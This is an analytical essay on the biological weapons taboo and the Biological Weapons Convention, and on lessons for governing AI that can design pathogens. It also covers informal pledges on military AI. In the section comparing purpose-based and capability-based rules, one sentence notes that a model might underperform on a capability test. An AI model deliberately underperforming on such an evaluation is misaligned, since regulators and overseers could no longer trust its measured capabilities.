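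In the mid-twentieth century, the taboo against biological weapons may have discouraged governments from using them, but it did little to stop governments from making and keeping them. During the Second World War, Britain made five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax to drop on German pastures if Germany used germs first. The United States built a much larger programme and kept it until 1969.

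### How scholars look for a norm's effect

The effect of a norm is hard to demonstrate because nothing happens when the norm works. *Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, addresses this problem for chemical and nuclear weapons. It begins with cases in which a state had the weapon, had a military reason to use it and had no retaliation in kind to fear. For example, the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands. It also dropped no nuclear bombs in the crises of the late 1940s and early 1950s, when it had a near-monopoly on them.

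They also compare how governments defended themselves at different times. Germany argued during the First World War that gas was no crueller than shells. In the debate over the Geneva Protocol, the American senator David Reed claimed that gas was kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. By the time Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s, nobody was still arguing that it was humane. Iraq admitted nothing until the last year of the war, and then claimed to support the general ban while defending its territory. In *Rules of Engagement*, an episode of the history programme BackStory, Price suggests that Iraq's denials helped to confirm that using gas was abnormal.

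Price and Tannenwald then question the practical explanations. Armies in the Second World War avoided gas partly because they were poorly prepared for gas warfare. But they were unprepared partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

This opposition owed much to accident and to failed treaties. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas shells before anyone had developed them, largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Armies ignored the ban in the First World War. In 1922 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, got a ban on gas into a naval treaty against the unanimous advice of a subcommittee of experts. The treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis for the Geneva Protocol. Neither ban had much legal effect, but later negotiators could cite and reaffirm them.

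The method shows fairly convincingly that fear of retaliation was not the only restraint, but less convincingly that a norm explains the rest. Price and Tannenwald concede that a shortage of bombs, doubts about their effect and chance also kept nuclear weapons from being used in particular crises, and that moral and practical motives are hard to separate.

The method is harder to apply to biological weapons because commanders who needed to take ground within days had little reason to use them. American restraint in Korea and Vietnam and Soviet restraint in Afghanistan resemble the cases that Price and Tannenwald chose, but there may have been no temptation for the norm to restrain.

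They also found that the norm protected some people less than others. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936 and maintained that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Those who carried out germ attacks in China and southern Africa also often regarded their victims as inferior. But these victims could not retaliate in kind, so we cannot tell whether the attackers felt less bound by the norm or had less to fear.

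### The legal ban

Carus's count of biological weapons programmes rises after 1975 to a peak in 1990. The Soviet Union and South Africa ran their programmes as members of the Convention, and Iraq had signed it. If the Convention had been the main restraint, programmes should have become rarer over that period, especially among its members.

The number of states with biological weapons programmes did fall later, and Bain and Cirincione (2006) wrote in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* that it was lower than 15 years earlier. But in those years the Soviet Union collapsed, a coalition defeated Iraq and forced it to accept inspectors, and apartheid ended in South Africa. These events explain the biggest changes better than a treaty that had been in force all along.

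Most states that once had biological weapons had given them up by the time they joined the Convention, according to Bertherat and colleagues' collection. This fits the argument that states often sign treaties that require little change from them. It doesn't prove that the treaty had no effect, since a government may close a programme because it intends to join. Nor can anyone count the governments with good laboratories that might have started a programme without the Convention.

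The Convention took effect in 1975, so it cannot explain why states refrained from using biological weapons before then. The United States was also not a party to the Geneva Protocol when it fought in Korea and Vietnam.

### Weapons that did not work very well

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies how weapons programmes fail, argues in Bertherat and colleagues' collection that biological weapons are not very useful. The American programme lasted 27 years, cost about $700 million and produced only a small arsenal of bombs. At the Soviet institute Vector, experienced virologists needed five years to set up production of smallpox, even with help from the scientists who had designed the weapon. American researchers found that botulinum toxin stopped being toxic when they turned it into an aerosol. She concludes that the main obstacle is acquiring practical skill with fragile organisms, which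 takes years of laboratory work and cannot be learned from documents.

This explanation fits most of the record. It accounts for the many small programmes that soon closed, and for attackers' preference for sabotage and assassination, where a slow illness that looks natural is an advantage. Even Japan's attacks partly support it. A Japanese prisoner told American interrogators that over 10,000 Japanese soldiers fell ill in 1942 after entering an area their own army had contaminated.

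The Soviet Union funded its biological weapons programme for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the view that states avoid these weapons because they aren't useful. American field trials also suggested that germs could kill on a large scale. Bentley goes further and argues that because experts disagree about whether the weapons are useful, lack of usefulness cannot explain why states don't use them, which leaves the taboo as the explanation. This does not follow, because leaders act on what they believe about a weapon, whatever experts later conclude, and a leader who thought it effective might still fear retaliation.

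The ban also affects how useful biological weapons are. A secret programme has to divide its work among separate sites and stop its scientists from talking to each other, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts among the serious obstacles in most past programmes. Moving fragile cultures to hide them from inspectors can ruin them. She therefore thinks the United States was wrong to reject inspections in 2001 on the grounds that they would be imperfect. If she is right, the Convention made biological weapons somewhat less useful by forcing programmes to work in secret, and inspections would have made them even less useful.

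### Fear of retaliation

All the attackers in the table chose enemies that could not, or probably could not, retaliate in kind. This is what one would expect if fear of retaliation restrained them elsewhere. The usual example of such restraint is Iraq in 1991. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein in a letter that Iraq would pay "a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, and Iraqi officials later said they had taken this as a nuclear threat.

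But the letter threatened the same consequences for destroying Kuwait's oil installations, and Iraqi troops still set fire to more than 600 oil wells. According to Price and Tannenwald, American officials had effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons. Saddam may still have believed the threat about biological weapons and not the one about oil, but the letter alone can't show that deterrence worked.

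Deterrence explains even less about why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use biological weapons against weaker enemies. It also depends on knowing who attacked. Ehinger, in *Norms Against Bioweapons Use Are Unraveling*, objects to threatening nuclear retaliation for biological attacks because investigators cannot trace such an attack with enough certainty. Covert attackers are the hardest to deter, and most of the known attacks since 1945 were covert.

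Nuclear weapons may also have made biological weapons seem unnecessary. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang found that states with nuclear weapons appear much less likely to start chemical or biological programmes, though Poor Toulabi disputes the quality of their data. But the Soviet Union expanded its biological programme while it had thousands of nuclear warheads.

### What the Convention added to the norm

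Before the Convention, a government could hardly accuse another of wrongdoing for keeping biological weapons, because the Geneva Protocol banned only their use. So when the British and American governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev about Biopreparat, they relied on a rule that had not existed twenty years earlier. A taboo on use would not have helped them, because the Soviet Union had not used the weapons against anyone.

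The treaty also gives governments a common standard. Its preamble calls biological warfare "repugnant to the conscience of mankind." Governments still argue about whether a particular laboratory is legal, but no government claims a right to biological weapons. A false accuser can also use this standard, as Russia did when it took its complaint about Ukrainian laboratories to the Security Council.

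The convention's membership grew from 183 states in early 2021 (Cross, 2021) to 190 in 2025, with Egypt and Israel still outside. Near-universal membership makes it hard for a government to dismiss the ban as a rule that only other states have accepted. But joining is easy without inspections, so the number of members is a better measure of what states are willing to say in public than of what they do.

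Article IV has probably had the most concrete effect, because it turned a promise between governments into criminal law, which gives police grounds for arrest that a taboo among states does not. Britain passed its Biological Weapons Act in 1974. A 1989 American law made developing or possessing biological weapons a federal crime, punishable by up to life in prison. In 1995 prosecutors used it to convict two members of an anti-government group in Minnesota who had obtained ricin, a poison from castor beans.

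### Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group

Many governments never passed such laws, and the Convention did not bind states that had not joined it. In April 2004 the UN Security Council addressed part of this problem with Resolution 1540, which requires every UN member to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control the relevant materials and exports. The Council acted two months after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad.

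Resolution 1540 was a binding decision of the UN Security Council, not a treaty or an informal norm. It applied to every UN member at once, without ratification, about seven months after President George W. Bush asked for it. Several governments complained that the Council's fifteen members were making law for the rest of the world. A committee reviews national reports but cannot punish a state that does nothing, and the resolution does not address a government's own weapons programme. The Council can also pass such a resolution only if no permanent member vetoes it.

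The Australia Group is entirely informal. Australia brought together 15 governments and the European Commission in 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. The members agreed on common lists of goods that should need an export licence, and in the early 1990s they added germs, toxins and equipment such as fermenters. They also tell each other when they refuse a licence, so that a buyer refused by one country can't simply go to another.

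Article III of the Convention already forbade states from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, but it did not specify which sales to stop. In the 1980s an American culture collection sent anthrax strains to Iraq under government export licences. The Australia Group's lists gave licensing officers specific items to check for.

The group now has 42 countries and the European Union as members, but not Russia or China. Iran and some developing countries see it as a cartel that breaks the promise of scientific exchange in Article X. The group is good evidence that informal arrangements can make a treaty more effective, but poor evidence that they can replace one, because its members refuse sales to enforce bans that treaties had already established when the group formed or, for chemical weapons, established soon afterward.

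### Is the norm weakening?

Ehinger argues that biotechnology is removing the practical barriers that once discouraged biological weapons. An attacker with a disease that harmed only people with certain genetic markers would no longer have to fear infecting its own side. Such weapons remain hypothetical. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, likewise suggest that Nixon's judgement that biological weapons were uncontrollable may need revising now that AI can help design pathogens.

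Ehinger also cites attacks around laboratories in Ukraine and Sudan. Such fighting is dangerous, but it is weak evidence of whether the armies involved would use disease as a weapon.

Payne (2010), in *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo*, doubts the value of relying on a taboo among states when non-state groups might be the threat. *Chemical and Biological Weapons in the ‘New Wars’* finds that the treaties have survived reasonably well, but warns that chemical and biological weapons could slowly become legitimate if governments neglect the norm while science and warfare change.

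Bentley thinks the norm has become stronger. When the Soviet programme came to light, other governments condemned it and the United States did not restart its own. She argues that COVID-19 then showed everyone what a biological attack might look like, and points to American and British security strategies from 2022 and 2023 that promise to uphold the norm. Officials give up nothing by making such promises, so the American restraint is better evidence. Even that is ambiguous, since the United States had given up its weapons partly because it considered them useless and had little reason to want them back.

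Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI has removed the old obstacles. She argues that a language model can supply information but not the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires, such as knowing how hard to press when crushing cells to extract what a virus needs to grow. She wrote before OpenAI began rating its models High for biological capability. Those ratings rest largely on tests of knowledge and planning, so they do not show whether a novice with a model's help could make a working weapon.

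### How much credit the norm deserves

The strongest evidence for an informal norm comes from the thirty years between 1945 and the Convention's entry into force, when several states owned biological weapons and no treaty banned possession, yet the weapons were used very little. The Geneva Protocol already existed, however, so the norm had some legal support even then. The record could also have been much the same without any norm, because the weapons were not very useful.

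Unlike the norm against using biological weapons, the expectation that no state should even own them is largely a product of the Convention and of Nixon's renunciation, which made the treaty possible. It failed to restrain the Soviet leaders, who wanted the weapons and expected to keep them secret. The biological case gives moderate support to the claim that norms restrain use, and much less to the claim that a norm without a treaty would have stopped states from building the weapons. The norm has not been tested, for either use or possession, on a weapon that most generals thought cheap, precise and reliable.

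## Which parts of the biological precedent carry over to AI capabilities?

By 1969 American officials had concluded that biological weapons were of little use to them. Few governments think that about AI, and companies sell their most capable models to millions of customers. The biological precedent therefore applies more closely to AI that designs pathogens than to AI that attacks networks or automates research.

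### Six points of comparison

| | Biological weapons around 1970 | Dangerous AI capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military value | Low for states with nuclear weapons | Low for pathogen design, high for cyberattack, possibly very high for automated research |
| Commercial value | None for the weapons, high for vaccines and drugs | High, often in the same model that poses the danger |
| Who holds it | Armies and state laboratories | Mostly private companies |
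| Definition | A test of purpose; a filled bomb is easy to recognise | No agreed definition or test |
| Visibility | Weapons plants can pass for vaccine plants | Large data centres are visible, but what a model can do is not |
| Reversing its spread | States can destroy stocks, though knowledge remains | Companies can withdraw models they host, but not copies they have released |

Military value probably matters most. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states weigh a weapon's usefulness against its horror, and that arms control most often succeeds with weapons that are not especially valuable. Governments have banned chemical weapons but failed to get rid of nuclear ones, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. By this standard, a nuclear power could give up AI that designs pathogens for much the same reasons that Nixon gave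 up biological weapons. Cyberattack is harder to give up because armies and intelligence agencies already rely on it. Automated research could be even more valuable, since it might speed up work on every other weapon.

The Convention placed almost no burden on industry, because no company sold biological weapons and vaccine makers could keep their fermenters. With AI, the commercial product is harder to separate from the dangerous capability. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives the example of Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far more toxic. The company found these candidates without a weapons programme, though nobody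 made the new molecules to check the predictions.

Definitions are a problem for any rule on new technology. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization." Narrower wording can fail too. The Hague declaration of 1899 banned gas only in projectiles, so Germany technically complied when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided this problem by covering lasers "specifically designed" to blind people, whatever their power. This wording resembles the Convention's general-purpose criterion. Lamberth and Scharre consider the laser ban a success so far.

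Biological weapons programmes and dangerous AI are both hard to identify from outside. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat also made real medicines, and a data centre looks the same whether its computers are training a chatbot or a cyberweapon. Cyberweapons add a difficulty that biological weapons did not. As Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, inspectors can count artillery shells without making them less effective. But a state that reveals its cyberweapons gives its enemies a chance to fix the flaws those weapons exploit.

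The United States had held biological weapons for more than 25 years when it began to destroy them, and the ban still came early enough to eliminate its arsenal. An AI ban might have to come earlier, because people can keep using copies of a released or stolen model even if its maker later agrees to a ban, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

The number of countries needed for an agreement is one comparison that favours AI, because the most capable models still come mainly from companies in the United States and China. Lamberth and Scharre argue that agreements are easier when they need fewer countries, as in the Cold War, when two superpowers could settle most of the terms. They think AI is too widespread for this, which is true of ordinary AI but less so of the most capable models.

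### Arms control bodies and AI companies

Nixon could renounce biological weapons by giving orders to his own army. But private companies hold most of the dangerous AI capabilities, and existing arms control bodies have no authority over those companies.

Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, describes this gap for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and published a report on AI in March 2026. It can consult AI companies, but it cannot make them submit their safety tests for review or consult it before releasing a model. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable organisation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has advertised for a manager to stop its models from helping people make chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job.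 Sofi compares this work to that of treaty inspectors, except that the new staff answer to company executives, who can overrule or dismiss them.

The gap reflects what governments have agreed so far, and they could close it. Inspectors can enter private chemical plants because states joined a treaty and then passed laws requiring the owners to admit them. Governments could do the same with AI companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues think states would accept outside checks on companies more easily than on their own military programmes, but they doubt that AI development will stay mainly in private hands.

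Private ownership makes a ban harder. Worries about drug companies' secrets were an argument against the proposed verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, although American chemical manufacturers had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI companies would have more to lose than either industry if a treaty restricted their main product.

### The argument from substitutes

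Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules and whether the rules apply to its development, spread or use. They are especially doubtful about "Verifiable Limits", under which great powers restrict their own development of a technology and let others check their compliance. They see no clear example of major powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.

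They attribute this to how states protect themselves. A small state can give up a weapon and rely on a great power for protection, which is partly why so many small states accepted the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A great power has no such protector, so if it gave up a decisive weapon and a rival cheated, it could lose its position before it could catch up. It would want inspections that reveal cheating early enough for it to respond. But inspections that thorough could also expose its own secrets and weaknesses, so great powers have refused them.

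A state that has a substitute for a banned weapon avoids much of the difficulty of verifying the ban. If it can answer cheating with another weapon, it does not need to detect the cheating early and can manage without inspectors.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Biological Weapons Convention fits this pattern, because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent than biological weapons. British analysts judged that biological warfare had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The ban also helped the nuclear powers keep their lead over states that could afford only a "poor state's WMD" (weapon of mass destruction). The parties could accept a treaty without verification because they did not see violations as a critical threat to their security.

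Nixon's remark to Safire about nuclear retaliation supports the view that great powers could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones. Nuclear weapons also made it safe for Soviet leaders to sign the Convention, but did not stop them from cheating. France and China had nuclear weapons too, yet stayed out of the Convention until 1984. Having a substitute seems to make it easier for a great power to join a ban, but does not guarantee that it will join or comply.

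### Possible counterexamples

Emery-Xu and colleagues test their claim against two other treaties. The Outer Space Treaty still allowed states to develop the weapons they had promised not to put in orbit. Other states could observe launches, and few officials thought weapons in orbit would be effective. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not yet work well, and the United States withdrew when they began to look workable.

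Other cases are harder to dismiss. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, then the main measure of naval power. They scrapped some and largely stopped building new ones for ten years. But they kept most of their fleets and put more effort into cruisers and aircraft carriers. Japan left the treaty system in the mid-1930s.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each admitted the other's inspectors. This shows that great powers will sometimes accept intrusive checks. But both countries could still reach the same targets with missiles launched from aircraft, submarines and more distant bases, so the treaty does not refute the claim about substitutes.

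The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of chemical weapons and has international inspectors. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it as a precedent for international verification in their own taxonomy. The convention fits their claim only because the great powers had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional weapons to use instead of chemical ones.

Nuclear testing is probably the best counterexample. By 1996 the five recognised nuclear powers had all stopped exploding test devices, which made it harder for them to develop their most powerful weapons, for which they had no substitute. But they gave up only a method of development. They kept their arsenals, which they could maintain using computer simulations and past test data. The later arms reduction treaties were similar, since each side kept enough warheads to retaliate and lost little by giving up the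 rest.

None of these cases clearly disproves the claim, partly because it is hard to disprove. Almost every weapon has some substitute, and people can decide after a ban that the banned weapon was never very powerful. The record covers only a few dozen treaties and does not show that an agreement without a substitute is impossible, but it suggests that people who expect such an agreement for AI need a better argument than the Convention.

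The argument also applies better to some AI capabilities than to others. A nuclear power that gave up AI for designing pathogens would still have its warheads, but it has no obvious replacement for AI that breaks into networks or speeds up research across the economy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that may be an exception. Rival states would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure. If such threats were credible, a state might feel safe without the most capable system, but nobody has tested them.

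Emery-Xu and colleagues think history better supports a club like the one the nuclear non-proliferation treaty created. A few powers would keep the technology, stop it from spreading, share some of its benefits and agree on norms for its use. They conclude that it is too soon to say whether such a club, verified limits or an international monopoly would work best for AI.

### The general-purpose criterion as an AI rule

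The Convention's ban covers agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Rewritten for AI models that can design dangerous pathogens, it might read:

> No party shall develop, acquire, keep or supply an AI model able to design dangerous pathogens if its training, or the terms of access to it, have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes.

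"Training" replaces "types" in this version, because what a developer trains a model to do can reveal its purpose. "Quantities" has no good equivalent, because a very large stock of anthrax is suspicious in itself, whereas one copy of a model can produce any number of designs. The closest is access, meaning who can use the model and with what safeguards.

The rule would forbid an army from training a model to design a virus that defeats an enemy's vaccines. It would also forbid a company from selling pathogen designs to anonymous customers, since no legitimate laboratory needs to buy them that way. A developer could remove a model's safeguards only for a peaceful reason, such as testing how dangerous the model is.

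The rule leaves much to judgment in vaccine research. Scientists designing a vaccine that still works after a virus mutates might ask a model which mutations would let the virus escape human antibodies. An attacker would want the same list and could get it by asking the same model the same question, so an inspector would have to judge what the users meant to do. A biodefence laboratory could go further and ask for new pathogens to test its detectors.

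The rule would also allow almost every general-purpose model on the market. A chatbot that can help with pathogens has many peaceful uses, and its developer may not have wanted it to have that ability.

A rule on capabilities would apply regardless of purpose. It could require a licence to train or supply any model that passes an agreed test of pathogen design. The table applies both rules to four hypothetical models.

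| Model | Purpose rule | Capability rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An army's model for designing a new biological weapon, which passes the test | Forbidden | Forbidden without a licence |
| A vaccine company's model, which passes the same test | Allowed | Forbidden without a licence |
| A general chatbot that passes the test, though nobody intended it to | Allowed if access has reasonable safeguards | Forbidden without a licence |
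| A weak model that an army trains for a weapons programme | Forbidden if it can design any dangerous pathogen | Allowed if it fails the test |

A government could apply the capability rule without proving anyone's intentions, but it would need a test that rivals trusted, and the model might underperform on that test. The licensing body would still have to consider purpose when deciding which vaccine projects deserved a licence. But it would do so before anyone used the model, and the developer would have to make the case for a licence.

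Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that the more finely a rule separates acceptable from unacceptable uses, the harder it is to detect violations in time. They say a ban on an obvious class, such as all models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, would be easier to police. Lamberth and Scharre likewise find that in wartime, states have generally obeyed complete bans better than rules with exceptions. However, a computing limit would be a poor way to control pathogen design, because specialised biology models can be much smaller than the largest language models.

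In July 2026 the United States adopted a middle course for laboratory research. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the government will not fund work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily, if the work could seriously harm society. Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of germs. Similar wording for AI would cover a chatbot that developed a dangerous ability by accident.

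Broad wording also has drawbacks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules on dangerous pathogen research, said the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Forty projects that the government had suspended in 2025 remained suspended. About half of them were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research places few restrictions on AI models. The virologist Wain-Hobson explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that purely computational work remains acceptable unless it leads to a dangerous agent or involves a foreign "entity of concern". Federally funded American scientists could therefore still use a model to design a dangerous virus, as long as nobody made it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life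 sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will set up a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together.

### A norm against mirror bacteria

Biologists have recently tried to establish a norm against creating mirror bacteria before anyone is able to make them. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost only one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not be able to infect them. However, mirror bacteria would be handicapped because they could digest fewer of the nutrients around them.

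In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe, and published a 299-page technical report with the article. Several of them had previously hoped to build such organisms, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The scientists estimated that the capability was at least ten years away. They did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which could serve as longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

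Support grew quickly. Participants in a 2025 biotechnology conference at Asilomar in California signed a similar statement, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, ECOticias reports. In July 2026, 19 months after the original warning, the US government listed the creation of mirror organisms among the research it will not fund, in a footnote to ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026).

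As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was wise at this stage, according to Huxiu. Britain's main research funder went no further than adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. One scientist told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that the warning about mirror life had paid too little attention to how immune systems and existing drugs might cope.

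Scientists also have to decide how early to stop work that could lead to mirror life. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, could help produce useful mirror molecules but would also be a step towards a living mirror cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists see mirror ribosomes as a red line. AI developers face a similar choice, since a ban on a finished dangerous capability might come too late and a ban on its components would stop useful work.

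The Carnegie Endowment suggests that a code of conduct and voluntary pledges by scientists and funders could prepare the way for stronger government action. The American funding rule is some evidence for this, though the government was already tightening its rules on dangerous pathogens for other reasons.

The norm against making mirror bacteria formed under unusually good conditions. No research group was known to be trying to build a mirror organism, according to BBC Science Focus, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded related projects as recently as 2019. No company sold one, and no army was known to want one. The norm also can't be broken yet, because nobody is able to make mirror bacteria. It is therefore better evidence that scientists can agree on a limit early than that people will respect the limit when the work becomes easy.

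AI companies compete to build the capabilities that a norm would forbid, and they already sell some of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that professional norms work best when profit and national security do not outweigh colleagues' disapproval. They note that an earlier Asilomar conference, on AI, produced principles but no concrete measures to contain the risks. A closer AI equivalent to the mirror-life norm might be a refusal to train models on detailed data about making viruses more contagious. Few companies would have to give up a product, though the refusal might deprive vaccine researchers of a useful tool.

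### Warnings about analogies

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and collected the main objections to doing so. Some objections rest on differences that Klyman and Piliero also stress, such as AI's many civilian uses and its private developers. Critics also argue that AI is hard to detect, that experts disagree about its risks, and that its future development is uncertain.

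The biological precedent avoids some of these objections because biology, like AI, has many civilian uses, and a weapons programme is hard to detect. But unlike AI models, pathogens did not improve every few months, and no company's income depended on making them more dangerous.

Hatz defends such comparisons by arguing that differences can be instructive too. If a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI, governments are better off knowing why. For example, the attempt to rewrite the general-purpose criterion shows how much the original relies on quantities. This defence works for careful comparisons, but much less well for a politician who mentions the Convention in one sentence to prove that rivals can always agree or that treaties never work.

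In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) doubt that the traditional model fits at all. They argue that treaties have worked by limiting things that states can define and monitor, whereas AI may matter most through the systems it changes. AI could make deadly biological capabilities possible before anyone can say with confidence that a weapons programme exists. They want AI companies, governments and weapons experts to agree on limits earlier, and in April 2026 they helped bring together more than 100 people for this purpose. The meeting led to seven principles, but it had no more authority over AI companies than the existing treaty bodies have.

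Part of the biological precedent applies directly to AI. The Convention bans developing biological weapons by any method, so a state that used an AI model to develop one would violate it. A government could also argue that Article IV, which covers private conduct, already obliges it to control models that give substantial help in developing such weapons, although the Convention does not mention software.

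## How well have the informal norms on AI held so far?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made more than a dozen public pledges about dangerous AI. How well a pledge has held depends on what it says, who joined, who stayed out, and what the signatories did when keeping it conflicted with their interests. Outsiders have not yet seen most of the pledges between states tested in this way. Companies have faced such tests, and their record is mixed at best. Several missed a deadline they had accepted in 2024, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

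### The Political Declaration of 2023

On 16 February 2023 the United States announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department described it as a series of "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. A Defense Department news report, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), presented it as part of an effort to "build strong norms".

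Governments that endorse the declaration agree to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, to weigh its risks against its benefits and to limit accidents and unintended bias, according to the text in Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The ten measures include legal reviews, testing and a way to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly, and none of them bans a weapon. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

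Support for the US guardrails on military use of AI rose quickly, from 31 states in DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* to 47 by late November 2023 and 54 the following March. China and Russia did not sign, and DailyAI suggests that they may have objected more to the American authorship than to the content. Israel and Ukraine had not signed by late 2023 either, which DailyAI thinks was probably because both were already using AI in their wars. If so, the states that had the most to lose from restraint avoided it by not signing.

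In March 2024, 161 participants from 60 countries met to discuss the Declaration and planned three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). But the Declaration gives its supporters no way to inspect each other's armed forces. As Rosen pointed out, outsiders can hardly tell whether a military used AI in an operation, so a government could ignore the Declaration without anyone noticing.

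### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit ended with a non-binding text. The table gives the endorsements for each text. Most of the data come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an RSIS commentary by two researchers in Singapore.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
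| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

Fifty of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit in Spain left without endorsing its text. The list in Spain's foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes ten states that joined afterwards, so the decline in endorsements since 2024 is less steep than it first looked. Ukraine is on the list, which suggests that a country at war did not expect the text to hinder it.

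Delegates gave several reasons for holding back. Quarrels between the United States and its European allies made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with the new text because it was more concrete than earlier ones.

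*REAIM Pathways to Action*, from Spain's foreign ministry, is not very concrete. In it, states agree to "consider" risk assessments before they deploy an AI system and to "encourage" clear chains of command. They will share information about their policies "where consistent with national security". A few commitments are firmer, such as those to conduct legal reviews and keep audit trails. But the text requires only an "appropriate" degree of human involvement, which depends on the circumstances, so an officer who approved a computer-generated list of targets after glancing at it for a few seconds could claim to have complied.

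If such mild wording lost the text about a quarter of its supporters, stricter wording would presumably have lost more. But the diplomatic quarrels happened at the same time, so the wording may not have been the main cause. The American absence also shows how easily a government can leave an informal norm. The United States endorsed the texts of 2023 and 2024 but not the next one, and it did not have to withdraw from the earlier two.

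### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, so the main gain was that China joined them.

The statement probably required neither government to give up much, because no leader has shown any wish to let a machine start a nuclear war. It doesn't settle how far armed forces may use AI before the decision to launch, to detect an attack, judge how serious it is and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might formally control the decision but depend almost entirely on software.

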